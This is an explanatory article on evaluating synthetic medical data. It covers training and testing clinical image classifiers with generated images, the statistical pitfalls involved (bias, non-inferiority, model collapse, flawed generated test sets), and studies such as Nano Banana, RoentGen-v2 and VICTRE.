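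Restricting the data to one task may not be necessary. Pilgram and colleagues took 12 medical datasets and chose the variables needed for one task in each. They then trained seven kinds of generator on those variables plus up to 120 others. For most generators, the additional variables had no significant effect on prediction in the original task. In the worst case, adding 120 of them lowered the AUROC by about 0.05. The study did not include repeated measurements over time, and it did not test Achterberg and colleagues' method. But it suggests that hospitals can often generate the whole dataset with little loss of performance on the task they have in mind.

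That doesn't make the whole dataset reliable for every later question. In the same study, generated data were usually better for prediction than for reproducing effect estimates. *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* describes how England's cancer registry avoids this problem. Outside researchers develop their analysis on generated records called the Simulacrum, and registry staff then run the finished code on the real data. The generated records have to be good enough for writing and testing the code, but the published results come from real patients.

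### Clinical notes

Written notes need their own checks because generated text is often tidier than what doctors write. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* tested software for selecting trial participants on artificial case descriptions. The paper warns that the software may do worse on real notes, which contain repetition, inconsistencies and conflicting entries. Generated notes therefore need some of these faults, as well as accurate medical content, to be realistic.

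Some developers generate notes from structured records, including Synthea's, and can then check whether each diagnosis, drug and date in the note agrees with the record. This check doesn't detect errors in the record itself. For example, if a Synthea patient's blood pressure wrongly never responds to treatment, a note that repeats this error would pass.

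## Testing whether generated images improve a clinical model

FID and similar measures are poor predictors of whether generated images will improve a clinical model, so developers have to train the model with and without the images and compare the results on data from real patients.

### Designing the experiment

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 real X-rays for training a collapsed-lung classifier, and a generator that can produce any number of additional images. The classifier's developers would train at least four versions of it.

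| Version | Real X-rays | Generated X-rays | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 2,000 | 0 | How good is the classifier already? |
| Generated only | 0 | 2,000 | Can generated images replace real ones? |
| Mixed | 2,000 | 2,000 | Does adding generated images help? |
| Size-matched | 1,000 | 1,000 | Is a generated image worth as much as a real one? |

All four versions should train for the same number of steps, or the mixed version may perform better only because it trained for longer. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* extended the size-matched design by replacing the real images a tenth at a time. Its leukaemia classifiers' performance on real patients stayed stable as the share of generated images rose.

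Generated images should also be compared with simpler methods. Conventional augmentation flips, rotates or recolours the real images. Reweighting makes errors on rare cases count for more during training, and oversampling repeats those cases. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained classifiers to find breast cancer in lymph node tissue and tested them on images from a hospital that stained its samples differently. Generated images combined with random colour changes raised accuracy by 48.5% relative to a classifier trained without augmentation, and by 3.2% relative to one trained with random colour changes alone.

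In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for photographs of injuries. They had 362 photographs of actors and manikins with simulated wounds, and trained classifiers for five tasks, such as recognising head trauma. Without augmentation, the classifiers assigned every case to the most common class. Several generators improved on this, but none consistently beat AugMix, a conventional method that combines randomly altered copies of each photograph. If the study had compared the generators only with no augmentation, it could have reported a success.

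Developers need to repeat each training run because a model's starting values and the order of its training images are random. Ideally, they also generate new images for each run. Zhang and colleagues did this three times but always tested on the same people, so their error estimates include variation from the generator but not from the selection of people for the test.

The test images must be real and preferably come from other hospitals. In the Nano Banana study, the pneumonia classifier had an AUROC of 0.994 on 50 generated X-rays that it had not trained on, far above its results on real patients. Developers should also use patients outside the test set to choose settings, such as the ratio of generated to real images or when to stop training. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) reports that generated faces raised a model's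 accuracy at recognising rare genetic syndromes from 68.8% to 74.3%. However, it selected the final version of each model on the same images used to measure accuracy, so both figures are probably too high.

### What 160 studies found

The October 2026 review by Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez compares results across 160 studies. Models trained only on generated images usually did worse than models trained on real ones. For outlining organs and lesions, the median change in Dice score was −10.2%. Adding generated images to real ones gave median gains of 4.0% in area under the curve and 1.2% in Dice score.

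These are relative changes, so a Dice score of 0.80 would fall to about 0.72 with generated images alone and rise to about 0.81 with both kinds. An AUROC of 0.80 would rise to about 0.83. The review suggests that outlining benefits less than classification because it needs labels that match the image precisely. A generated tumour that extends slightly beyond its labelled outline can still teach a classifier what a tumour looks like, but it teaches an outlining model to put the edge in the wrong place.

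The reviewers judged only 60 of the studies (38%) to have a low risk of bias. They had some concerns about 67 and serious concerns about 33. These ratings are approximate, since two reviewers rating separately agreed only 55% of the time before discussing their differences. The most common weakness was statistical reporting. More than 80% of the studies left out the sample size or a measure of uncertainty, so the reviewers could not give precise studies more weight. A study with 50 test patients therefore counts as much as one with 5,000. Some studies also contributed several comparisons, and several studies lacked a matched model trained on real data.

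### How selective publication could inflate the gains

A median gain of 4% could arise even if generated images had no effect. Suppose they have none, and the measured change in AUROC varies between studies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Half of the studies will find an improvement. If journals publish only those, the median published gain will be 0.02, which is 2.5% of an AUROC of 0.80.

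Researchers can add to this by choosing which of a study's results to report. A team that tries five ratios of generated to real images and reports the best one would typically find a gain of about 0.034, or 4.2%, if the five results varied independently. In practice the results share a baseline and test patients, so the inflation would be smaller.

This calculation does not show that the published gains are false. Researchers do publish unfavourable findings, such as the poor results for training on generated images alone, although these may be easier to publish next to a positive result for mixed training. The usual check for publication bias is whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, but so many studies omit the necessary figures that this check is hardly possible here.

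Unreliable claims of improvement are common in medical imaging generally. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers on all kinds of methods from a leading 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed to beat earlier work. In 86% of the classification papers, the estimated probability that this claim was false exceeded 5%. The median improvement in accuracy was 0.01, and confirming a difference that small would take at least eight times as many images as the median test set's 500.

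### The Nano Banana results

Peng and colleagues included most of the versions described above, but spread them over several tasks. For pneumonia, they trained the model ten times on generated chest X-rays and ten times on real ones. On the RSNA dataset, which has 14,863 real X-rays, the AUROC was 0.877 with generated training images (95% confidence interval 0.843 to 0.910) and 0.908 with real ones (0.891 to 0.925). They excluded X-rays that were abnormal for reasons other than lung opacity, which probably made the task easier than it would be in a hospital.

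The results on a second dataset, which includes children, were 0.792 and 0.845. The generated X-rays all depicted adults, so some of this drop may come from the difference in age. Cropping mattered much more on this dataset. When the researchers left the watermark and extra parts of the body in the generated images, the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.643, compared with a fall from 0.877 to 0.865 on RSNA. Whether a developer finds uncropped images nearly useless or almost as good as cropped ones could therefore depend on the test dataset.

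For the size-matched comparison, the researchers trained a model to predict which of three age groups a person belonged to from ultrasound scans of the neck arteries. The mean AUROC was 0.719 with 7,132 real training images and 0.729 when generated images replaced 240 of them, so the replacement did no detectable harm. But 240 images are only 3% of the training set, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers replaced half of it.

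Adding generated images without removing real ones raised the AUROC to 0.747 in the best of three variants, which added 120 images of people aged 40 to 44. Repeating existing images of that age group instead (oversampling) would help to show whether the generated images added information or only gave the group more weight.

Performance can also improve for unclear reasons. Adding generated ultrasound images reduced the average error in predicting body mass index (BMI) from 1.85 to 1.80. But when an expert tried to pick the person with the higher BMI in 50 pairs of these images, 18 answers were right, 16 were wrong and 16 were "cannot recognize". Peng and colleagues therefore leave open whether the model learned anything about BMI from the generated images.

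For retinal detachment, the AUROC of the classifier trained on generated images fell from 0.963 on a public dataset to 0.663 on a private cohort. The comparison model, VisionFM, dropped to 0.628 on the same cohort, so the classifier's lower score is not clear evidence that the generated data failed. The classifier's small lead over VisionFM means little because the private cohort has only 141 photographs, 30 of them with a detached retina. By a standard formula, the classifier's AUROC on that cohort is uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction. The published interval, 0.627 to 0.698, is much narrower, perhaps because it reflects differences between training runs more than differences between patients.

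### Why a non-significant difference is not equivalence

The non-significant result on RSNA is compatible with no difference, but it may also be compatible with a large one. If the two published intervals are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.07 to +0.01, so training on generated images could be considerably worse than training on real ones, or slightly better.

The problem is more obvious for kidney stones on CT, where the AUROC was 0.711 with generated training images and 0.749 with real ones. This difference was not significant either, but the same calculation gives an interval from −0.22 to +0.15, so the study could easily have missed the difference between a good classifier and a poor one.

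To show that generated images can replace real ones, developers need to set a margin, the largest loss in performance they would accept. The generated images are non-inferior if the whole confidence interval excludes any loss larger than the margin. With a margin of 0.03, the possible results include the following.

| 95% interval for the change in AUROC | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.02 to +0.01 | Non-inferior |
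| −0.025 to −0.005 | Significantly worse, but still non-inferior |
| −0.07 to +0.01 (Nano Banana on RSNA) | Undecided |
| −0.07 to −0.04 | Unacceptably worse |

Equivalence is stricter because it also rules out a gain larger than the margin. Developers have to fix the margin in advance because they could otherwise choose one that their result satisfies. The Nano Banana result would pass with a margin of 0.10.

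The margin should depend on the harm a loss would cause. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an AUROC loss of 0.08 to 0.13 lowers sensitivity by about 5% to 10% at the same false alarm rate. For collapsed lungs, this could mean missing up to 100 more cases per 1,000, so a margin of 0.10 would be hard to defend.

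A more precise study could settle the question. If the generated X-rays really are as good as the real ones, a study would need a standard error of about 0.011 on the difference to have an 80% chance of showing this with a margin of 0.03. The standard error in the Nano Banana study was roughly 0.019. Adding test patients would hardly help, because the RSNA test set is already so large that it contributes little to the uncertainty. About three times as many training runs might be enough, provided each used newly generated images. Peng and colleagues used the same generated images in all ten runs but drew new real images for each.

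### Calibration and decision curves

Even proven equivalence in AUROC would not show that doctors could use the two classifiers in the same way. A poorly calibrated classifier that overestimates risk will raise too many false alarms at a given threshold. Decision curve analysis measures the consequences. It calculates the net benefit of acting on the classifier's predictions:

Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

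N is the number of patients, and p is the risk at which doctors would act. If p is 10%, then p / (1 − p) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one detected case.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. At a 10% risk threshold, a well-calibrated classifier flags 45 of them and 90 healthy patients, which gives a net benefit of 0.045 − 0.090/9 = 0.035. Another classifier ranks the patients identically but overestimates their risks, so it flags 48 sick and 350 healthy patients. Its AUROC is the same, but its net benefit is 0.048 − 0.350/9 = 0.009. Treating nobody gives a net benefit of 0, and treating everybody gives −0.056. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds.

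Peng and colleagues found mixed results for calibration and net benefit. For kidney stones, the model trained on generated images was better calibrated and generally had a higher net benefit. On RSNA, the model trained on real X-rays was generally better on both measures, although the difference in AUROC was not significant. In several tests, models trained only on generated images tended to overestimate risk.

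### Effects on patient groups and rare findings

Developers often add generated images to help patient groups that the real data underrepresent, so they need to report results for each group. Moroianu and colleagues reported them for chest X-ray classifiers trained on 66,000 real images, 565,000 images generated by RoentGen-v2, or both. They also trained classifiers on generated images first and then on real ones. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all findings.

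| Real test data | Real only | Mixed | Generated first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, the source of the training data | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

On patients from the source hospital, mixing generated images with real ones made no difference, but training on the same generated images before the real ones helped. A poor result from mixed training therefore doesn't prove the images are useless. Averaged over the five datasets, the relative gain was 2.7% with mixing and 6.5% with generated images first. However, the real-only classifier had started from a network trained on everyday photographs. A stricter comparison would use a network first trained on real X-rays from other hospitals.

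The order of training also affected fairness. Starting training with generated images reduced the gap in underdiagnosis between the best and worst groups by 19.3% on average. Underdiagnosis here means the classifier reports "no finding" for a patient who has one. Large differences remained, with a gap of 0.519, down from 0.614, among groups defined by age and sex on MIMIC-CXR.

Gaps between groups can be misleading without the results for each group, because a gap can grow when every group improves or shrink when the best group gets worse. On PadChest, the AUROC gap between age and sex groups grew from 0.295 to 0.315, although the model improved for every group. On MIMIC-CXR, it improved for seven of the eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity, all but Asian women. RoentGen-v2 was trained on only 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients, and the researchers used it to generate 97,903. The generator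 may have had too few examples, or the test may have included too few Asian women to detect a gain.

Ktena and colleagues had already found in 2024 that generated images improved fairness, using stronger baselines and five repetitions. On chest X-rays from a different institution, generated images raised the average AUROC by 5.2% and reduced the gap between men and women by 44.6%. For skin photographs, the researchers limited one sex to at most 100 training images. Generated images then raised sensitivity for high-risk conditions such as melanoma by 63.5% on Australian patients. Conventional augmentation also improved performance but made the classifier less fair, while oversampling narrowed the gap only slightly.

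The skin result is not fully independent, because the generator had also trained on unlabelled photographs from the Australian source. The chest X-ray generator had not trained on images from the outside institution. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that fairness achieved on familiar data does not carry over to new settings, so it is important to test fairness at outside hospitals.

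Rare findings need separate results too. *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) divided lung nodules into three types and three sizes. Adding generated nodules left the AUROC for common solid nodules above 0.97, and the largest gains were for the rarer part-solid and ground-glass types. An overall average would have hidden much of this benefit. But one of the reported p-values is 0.046, which is weak evidence when comparing nine combinations of type and size. If the generated nodules had no effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 37%.

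### When real images are scarce

A shortage of real images affects the generator as well as the clinical model. Zhang and colleagues found that their GAN nearly copied training photographs, while other generators produced distorted anatomy or clean, well-lit wounds that were easier to classify than the originals. Such images do little to help the classifier with the cases it gets wrong. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) similarly reports that generators trained on few blood cell images reproduced the cells' overall appearance but missed the details of the nucleus and staining that distinguish cell types.

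Generated images seem to help more when the generator has learned from much more data than the clinical model. After training on RoentGen-v2's images, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on 66,000. This could help a small hospital, but it does not reduce the total number of patients needed, because RoentGen-v2 had learned from about 68,000 real X-rays. Broad training does not guarantee useful images, though. Zhang and colleagues also tried an image generator from OpenAI, and its pictures of wounds looked realistic but were too similar to one another.

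An improvement over a weak baseline can look impressive even if the model is still unfit for use. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, for example, the baseline model, trained on 181 real bone scans, had AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.626 on four outside cohorts.

Protecting privacy makes data scarcity harder to overcome. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on equal numbers of images from three kinds of generator and tested them on real images. GANs and diffusion models remained useful with more privacy-protecting noise than variational autoencoders, which compress images and learn to reconstruct them.

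### Repeated training on generated images

Generated images can end up in the data used to train later generators, and each generation may add to the errors of the last. Suppose 5% of real X-rays show a collapsed lung, and each generator produces the condition 20% less often than it appears in its training data. The share falls to 4% in the first generation. If every later generator learns only from the previous one's images, the share falls to about 2% after four generations and eventually approaches zero. If half of each training set is real, the share settles at about 3.3%, so real data stop the decline but do not fully correct the generators' bias.

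He and colleagues trained a generator on real chest X-rays, then trained each new generator only on images from the one before, always starting from the same pretrained model. FID rose from 22.9 in the first generation to 115.9 in the fourth. Common findings such as an enlarged heart remained, but pneumonia became much rarer, and the share of men grew from 53% to 70%.

Even without repetition, classifiers trained on 5,000 generated images did worse on most conditions than classifiers trained on 5,000 real X-rays. AUROC was 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones gave no consistent improvement. This contrasts with the RoentGen-v2 results, but the two studies differed in their generators, the number of images and the order of training. The test set had only 500 X-rays, too few for reliable results on rare conditions.

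The researchers ran a similar experiment with a model that writes reports on X-rays. The X-rays were always real, but each generation of the model learned from the previous generation's reports. By the fourth generation, the share of reports that wrongly gave the all-clear to patients with serious findings had risen from 13% to 40%. Two analyses of collapsed lung (pneumothorax) gave conflicting results. In one, detection fell from 82% to 30%. In the other, the model identified the condition in 95% of all images, even though it also classified 95% as normal. This may be because the second analysis counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" as positive findings.

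Producing more generated images did not prevent the decline. With five times as many by the fourth generation, FID was only about 10% better and the share of men was just as high. Keeping real images in each training set worked better, but it helped with some problems more than others. With 50% real images, the share of men stayed at 53%. The distortion in patients' ages was 10.3 years without real images, no better with 25% real images, and still 7.6 years with 75%. When the researchers also removed the generated images least similar to real ones, 25% real images preserved image quality almost as well as 50% did without this filter. Such a filter could remove rare but valid cases, so its effect on them needs a separate check.

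Training with no real images is a deliberately severe test, and He and colleagues expect contamination to be more gradual in practice. They recommend permanently labelling AI-generated content in health records so that developers can recognise it later. For a generator obtained elsewhere, the data lineage should also record how much of its training data came from earlier generators.

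## Building a test set from generated cases, and how it can hide failures

Flaws in a generated test set directly distort the measured performance of the clinical model. The set can contain the wrong mix of cases, and its cases can be easier or harder for the model than the real ones they represent.

### The error of a generated test set

Suppose developers sort the patients who have a disease into types, such as large and small collapsed lungs. Type i makes up a share pᵢ of real cases and a share qᵢ of generated ones. The model detects a share sᵢ of the real cases of that type and a share tᵢ of the generated ones. Its true sensitivity is then Σ pᵢsᵢ, while the generated test set gives Σ qᵢtᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢsᵢ splits the difference into two parts:

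Σ qᵢtᵢ − Σ pᵢsᵢ = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)sᵢ + Σ qᵢ(tᵢ − sᵢ)

The sum containing qᵢ − pᵢ is the mix error, which is zero if the generated set has the same proportion of each type as real patients. The sum containing tᵢ − sᵢ is the difficulty error, which is zero if the model detects each type as well in generated images as in real ones. Either error can be positive or negative, so the two can cancel out.

The same formula works for false alarms if developers sort healthy people into types. For instance, skin folds can look like the edge of a collapsed lung on an X-ray. If a generator never produces X-rays with skin folds, the test will underestimate a classifier's false alarm rate.

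### How the worse model can win

Suppose 10% of real collapsed lungs are atypical. The patients might have been lying on their backs. In that position, the air collects at the front of the chest and the usual line may not be visible. The generator makes only 1% of its cases atypical, but each generated case is exactly as hard as a real one of the same type, so there is no difficulty error.

| | Share of real cases | Share of generated cases | Model A detects | Model B detects |
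|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 99% | 95% | 93% |
| Atypical | 10% | 1% | 50% | 80% |

Model A detects 95% of the more common kind of collapsed lung and 50% of the rarer kind, while model B detects 93% and 80%. The rarer kind makes up 10% of collapsed lungs in patients but only 1% in the generated set. In patients, A has a sensitivity of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905, and B has 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.917. On the generated set, A scores 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.946, and B scores 0.99 × 0.93 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.929. A hospital that chose by the generated test would pick A and miss 12 more of every 1,000 collapsed lungs than it would with B.

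The generated set raises A's measured sensitivity by 0.041 but B's by only 0.012. It replaces 9% of the cases, all atypical, with typical ones, so the mix error is 0.09 times the gap between a model's detection rates for typical and atypical cases. That gap is 45 percentage points for A and 13 for B. A test set that lacks hard cases therefore overstates sensitivity most for the model that handles those cases worst.

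Generating more cases doesn't help. With 10,000 generated positives, the 95% confidence interval for A runs from about 0.941 to 0.950, which excludes the true value of 0.905. A sample of 100 real patients would give a much wider interval, about 0.06 on either side of the estimate, but that interval would usually contain the true value.

Which model is better depends on how common atypical cases are. A scores 2 points higher on typical cases and B scores 30 points higher on atypical ones, so A is better overall only if fewer than 6.25% of cases are atypical. Developers who are unsure of the real share can report this threshold along with the scores.

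### Correcting the mix

Developers can correct the error caused by the wrong mix of cases by calculating the detection rate for each type and weighting it by that type's share among real patients. The 10,000 generated positives include 100 atypical cases, of which A detects about 50. Giving the atypical cases a weight of 10% instead of 1% brings A's estimated sensitivity back to 0.905.

However, the result now depends heavily on those 100 cases. The margin of error for A grows from 0.004 to 0.011, and B's lead of 0.012 could be due to chance if the two models' errors are unrelated. A better approach is to generate 5,000 cases of each type and weight the results afterwards, which makes the same lead statistically significant. An advantage of generated data is that developers can produce as many rare cases as they need, as long as they don't mistake the proportions they chose for those in a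 hospital.

Reweighting requires the real share of each type of case, which has to come from patient data. Developers also have to know that the type exists and have some examples of it. Reweighting can't correct for atypical cases that the generator never produces.

Reweighting can't correct the difficulty error. Suppose another generator makes exactly 10% of its cases atypical but shows the edge of the lung too clearly in them, so that A detects 90% of them and B 92%. A scores 0.945 and B 0.929, almost the same as with the wrong mix. The proportions are already right, so reweighting changes nothing, and nothing in the generated set reveals the problem.

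Testing A on 20 real atypical cases can expose this error, even though 10,000 generated cases hid it. If A detected 90% of atypical collapses, it would have about a 1% chance of missing six or more of the 20. At its true detection rate of 50%, that chance is 98%.

### Missing types of case

Some gaps in a generated test set come from the generator's training data. One of the two mammography generators that Kahaki and colleagues examined was trained only on images taken at an angle from the side. Screening normally also includes a view from above, so a test set from this generator would not show how a clinical model handles half of the usual images.

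A generated set can also contain fewer distinct cases than its size suggests. For their pathology example, Kahaki and colleagues generated ten images from the cell outlines of each of 16 real images. If a clinical model fails on one arrangement of cells, it may fail on all ten versions. If the ten versions always gave the same result, the 160 images would carry no more information than 16, and a confidence interval that treated them as independent would be about three times too narrow. The simulated head CT scans had a similar weakness because they were all variations on one digital head.

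### Exaggerated signs of disease

Many diffusion models have a guidance setting that controls how strongly the requested labels influence the image. *Synthetically Enhanced* showed in 2023 how much this setting can affect a test. The researchers generated three copies of a set of 72,053 chest X-rays, using a different guidance setting for each copy. Every copy had the same combination of age, sex, race and findings as the original, so differences in these characteristics can't explain the results.

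The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise 14 labels, using either the real X-rays or one of the copies. The classifier trained on real X-rays had an AUROC of 0.805 on real X-rays.

| Guidance setting | FID | Real-trained classifier on generated X-rays | Classifier trained on the copy, on generated X-rays | Classifier trained on the copy, on real X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 0.791 | 0.802 | 0.797 |
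| 4 | 7.4 | 0.920 | 0.967 | 0.741 |
| 7.5 | 13.9 | 0.925 | 0.984 | 0.698 |

At a guidance setting of 4, a common choice, the classifier trained on real data appeared far better than it was, with an AUROC of 0.920 instead of 0.805. The researchers attribute this to strong guidance exaggerating the signs of disease and making them easier to detect. FID was only slightly worse at 4 than at 0, so it was little help in detecting the problem.

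The generated tests also ranked the classifiers wrongly. At a setting of 7.5, the classifier trained on generated X-rays scored 0.984 on the generated test, compared with 0.925 for the one trained on real X-rays. On real X-rays, it scored 0.698, compared with 0.805. It had learned to recognise the generator's exaggerated version of each disease, which doesn't appear in real patients.

The ranking was also reversed at a setting of 0, but the differences there were only about 0.01. The researchers used the test X-rays to choose the final version of each classifier, and the generator had trained on them too, so differences this small mean little. The differences at the higher settings are too large for this to explain.

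### Errors that the generator and the clinical model share

A clinical model can share a generator's errors even if it never trained on generated images. For instance, if both learned from the same archive, both may associate collapsed lungs with chest drains, and the clinical model will then do well on the generated test. In the formula, patients with collapsed lungs but no drains are a missing type, but the developers may not know to look for them.

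Using a generator that learned from different patients reduces this risk. In their review of generated radiology data, Sizikova and colleagues also suggest comparing data from different generation techniques. If a classifier scores 0.95 on images from a diffusion model and 0.80 on simulated ones, at least one of the results must be wrong for the intended patients. Agreement between the scores is weaker evidence that they are right, because two generators trained on the same archive can produce the same errors.

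### When the test makes a model look worse

Generated test sets can also understate performance. In *NodMAISI*, Tushar, Samei and colleagues (2025) compared MAISI-v2, a generator of chest CT scans, with NodMAISI, their extension of it that focuses on lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Both generators filled in an image from the outlines of the organs and nodules in a real scan, so every real scan had a generated counterpart. The generated scans were meant to contain the same nodules in the same places, which rules out a different mix of nodule sizes.

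The researchers ran an existing nodule detector on real scans of 195 nodules and on their twins. The table gives the detector's average sensitivity across seven thresholds, which allowed from one false alarm per eight scans to eight false alarms per scan.

| Nodule diameter | Nodules | Real scans | NodMAISI | MAISI-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 mm | 43 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 to under 20 mm | 90 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
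| 20 mm or more | 62 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| All | 195 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

MAISI-v2 often left out the nodule it was supposed to produce, or made it too faint. The detector appeared to miss most nodules in MAISI-v2's scans. Even without a limit on false alarms, it found only 2 of the 43 smallest nodules, compared with all 43 in the real scans. Many of the apparent misses were therefore probably wrong labels. FID hardly distinguished the two generators on this dataset, at 2.82 for MAISI-v2 and 2.62 for NodMAISI.

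Wrong labels can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose 10% of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show healthy lungs. A classifier that detects 95% of real collapses and raises false alarms for 5% of healthy people will have a measured sensitivity of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. One that detects just as many collapses but raises false alarms for 40% of healthy people will have a measured sensitivity of 0.895. The worse classifier scores higher because it flags more of the mislabelled healthy lungs, which the test counts as correct detections.

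The detector's overall sensitivity was 0.69 on NodMAISI's scans and 0.68 on real ones, but the results were this close only because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The smallest generated nodules were too hard to detect, which lowered overall sensitivity by about 8 percentage points, while the medium and large ones were too easy, which raised it by about 3 and 6 points. The detector did worst on the largest nodules in real scans but on the smallest in NodMAISI's, so a developer who relied on the generated test would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

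Averaging over thresholds hid a further discrepancy. With one false alarm allowed per eight scans, the detector's sensitivity was 0.54 on NodMAISI's scans and 0.35 on real ones. With eight false alarms allowed per scan, it was 0.81 on NodMAISI's scans and 0.96 on real ones. A hospital uses one threshold, and at most thresholds the generated scans would have given it a misleading estimate of the detector's sensitivity.

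The error also differed between datasets, so developers could not measure it once and correct for it afterwards. In a second dataset, with 256 nodules under 10 mm, NodMAISI's small nodules were slightly easier to detect than the real ones (0.61 compared with 0.56). A correction based on the first dataset would have made this estimate worse.

### Comparing devices with physics simulation

A comparison can be right even if both scores are wrong, as long as the errors are about the same size. This is more likely when developers compare two imaging devices, because a simulator can image the same digital patients with both.

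The best-known example is the VICTRE trial, described in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018). Tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices, so overlapping tissue hides less than on an ordinary mammogram. The researchers simulated tomosynthesis and mammography on 2,986 digital breasts and used 30 software readers to detect whether a given spot contained a lesion. They compared the results with a trial in which 31 radiologists had read both kinds of image from 326 women.

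| | Simulation | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, mammography | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| AUROC, tomosynthesis | 0.960 | 0.861 |
| Advantage of tomosynthesis, all lesions | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Advantage for masses | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Advantage for calcifications | 0.027 | −0.047 |

The simulation overstated performance by 0.083 for mammography and 0.099 for tomosynthesis. Because these errors are similar, they largely cancel when the two methods are compared, and the simulated advantage of 0.059 is well within the uncertainty of the human result. One likely reason for the high scores is that the software readers were given the location to check, while radiologists have to search the whole image.

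The researchers had adjusted the lesions in pilot runs until mammography performed about as well as in published studies, so the mammography score was not an independent prediction. But they could not have tuned the difference between mammography and tomosynthesis, because they didn't analyse tomosynthesis at that stage.

For calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, the simulation and the human trial gave opposite results. The human result is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.032 and only 29 calcified lesions, but a gap of 0.074 between the two results would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Badano and colleagues suggest that calcifications may look unrealistically sharp in the simulation because the digital patients don't move. The human trial also used a broader definition of calcified lesions and two views of each breast instead of one. Whatever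 the cause, the two methods' errors evidently did not cancel for this type of lesion.

The digital patients also varied less than real ones. Every mass was a copy of one model, and every group of calcifications was a copy of another. The simulation left out two other kinds of abnormality that made up 15% of the lesions in the human trial. Badano and colleagues present simulated trials as a way to reduce the number of patients in clinical trials, not to replace them all. They estimate that VICTRE needed a third of the human trial's resources.

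### Checking known trends

Simulation can also test whether a clinical model responds to changes as expected. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, used the VICTRE software to build the M-SYNTH dataset. It contains 1,200 digital breasts of four densities, with masses of different sizes and densities, imaged at five radiation doses. No hospital could collect such a set from patients, because it would have to X-ray the same women repeatedly.

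A model trained on 410 real mammograms and tested on M-SYNTH scored lower than models trained on M-SYNTH itself, but its scores followed similar trends. Larger and denser masses were easier to detect, and masses in dense breasts were usually the hardest to find, as radiologists would expect. Each test had only 50 images, so an AUROC of 0.80 would be uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction. The trends are more reliable than the individual scores because the same digital breasts reappear with different masses.

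If a model did better on small masses than on large ones, something would be wrong with either the model or the simulation. The expected trend is weaker evidence, since even a mediocre model should do better on large masses. Sizikova and colleagues also caution that the scores and the trends may not hold in patients.

### Do rankings of clinical models carry over to patients?

Clinical models differ in what they have learned, so their errors on generated images are less likely to cancel than those of two imaging devices. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, Tushar and Rubin (2026) tested whether model rankings carry over from generated to real images. They gave five vision-language models, which answer questions about images, 85,021 generated and 26,085 real CT slices of the lungs. The tasks were to detect whether a slice contained a nodule, assign the nodule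 to one of four size ranges, and identify which of the five lung lobes it was in. They showed each slice in four ways: plain, with a box around the nodule, with its outline, and with both.

The generated nodules were based on the shapes of nodules in the same seven datasets that supplied the real scans. To check whether this overlap explained the results, the researchers removed the generated nodules based on one dataset at a time and tested the models on that dataset's real scans.

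| Question | Average rank correlation | Best model on generated scans was also best on real ones | The same, without shared nodules | Real accuracy lost by choosing on generated scans, without shared nodules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a nodule? | 0.98 | 4 of 4 | 26 of 28 | 0.002 |
| How large is it? | 0.98 | 4 of 4 | 19 of 28 | 0.070 |
| Which lobe is it in? | 0.80 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 28 | 0.138 |

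For lobes, the model that scored highest on generated scans was never the best on real scans, despite a rank correlation of 0.80. When the slices showed the nodule's outline, Lingshu scored highest on generated scans but got 0.57 on real scans, compared with 0.77 for BiomedCLIP. A rank correlation measures agreement over the whole list, so swapping the top two of five models in otherwise identical rankings still leaves it at 0.9. A hospital that intends to buy one model needs to know how much performance it would lose by choosing the one that scored highest on the generated test.

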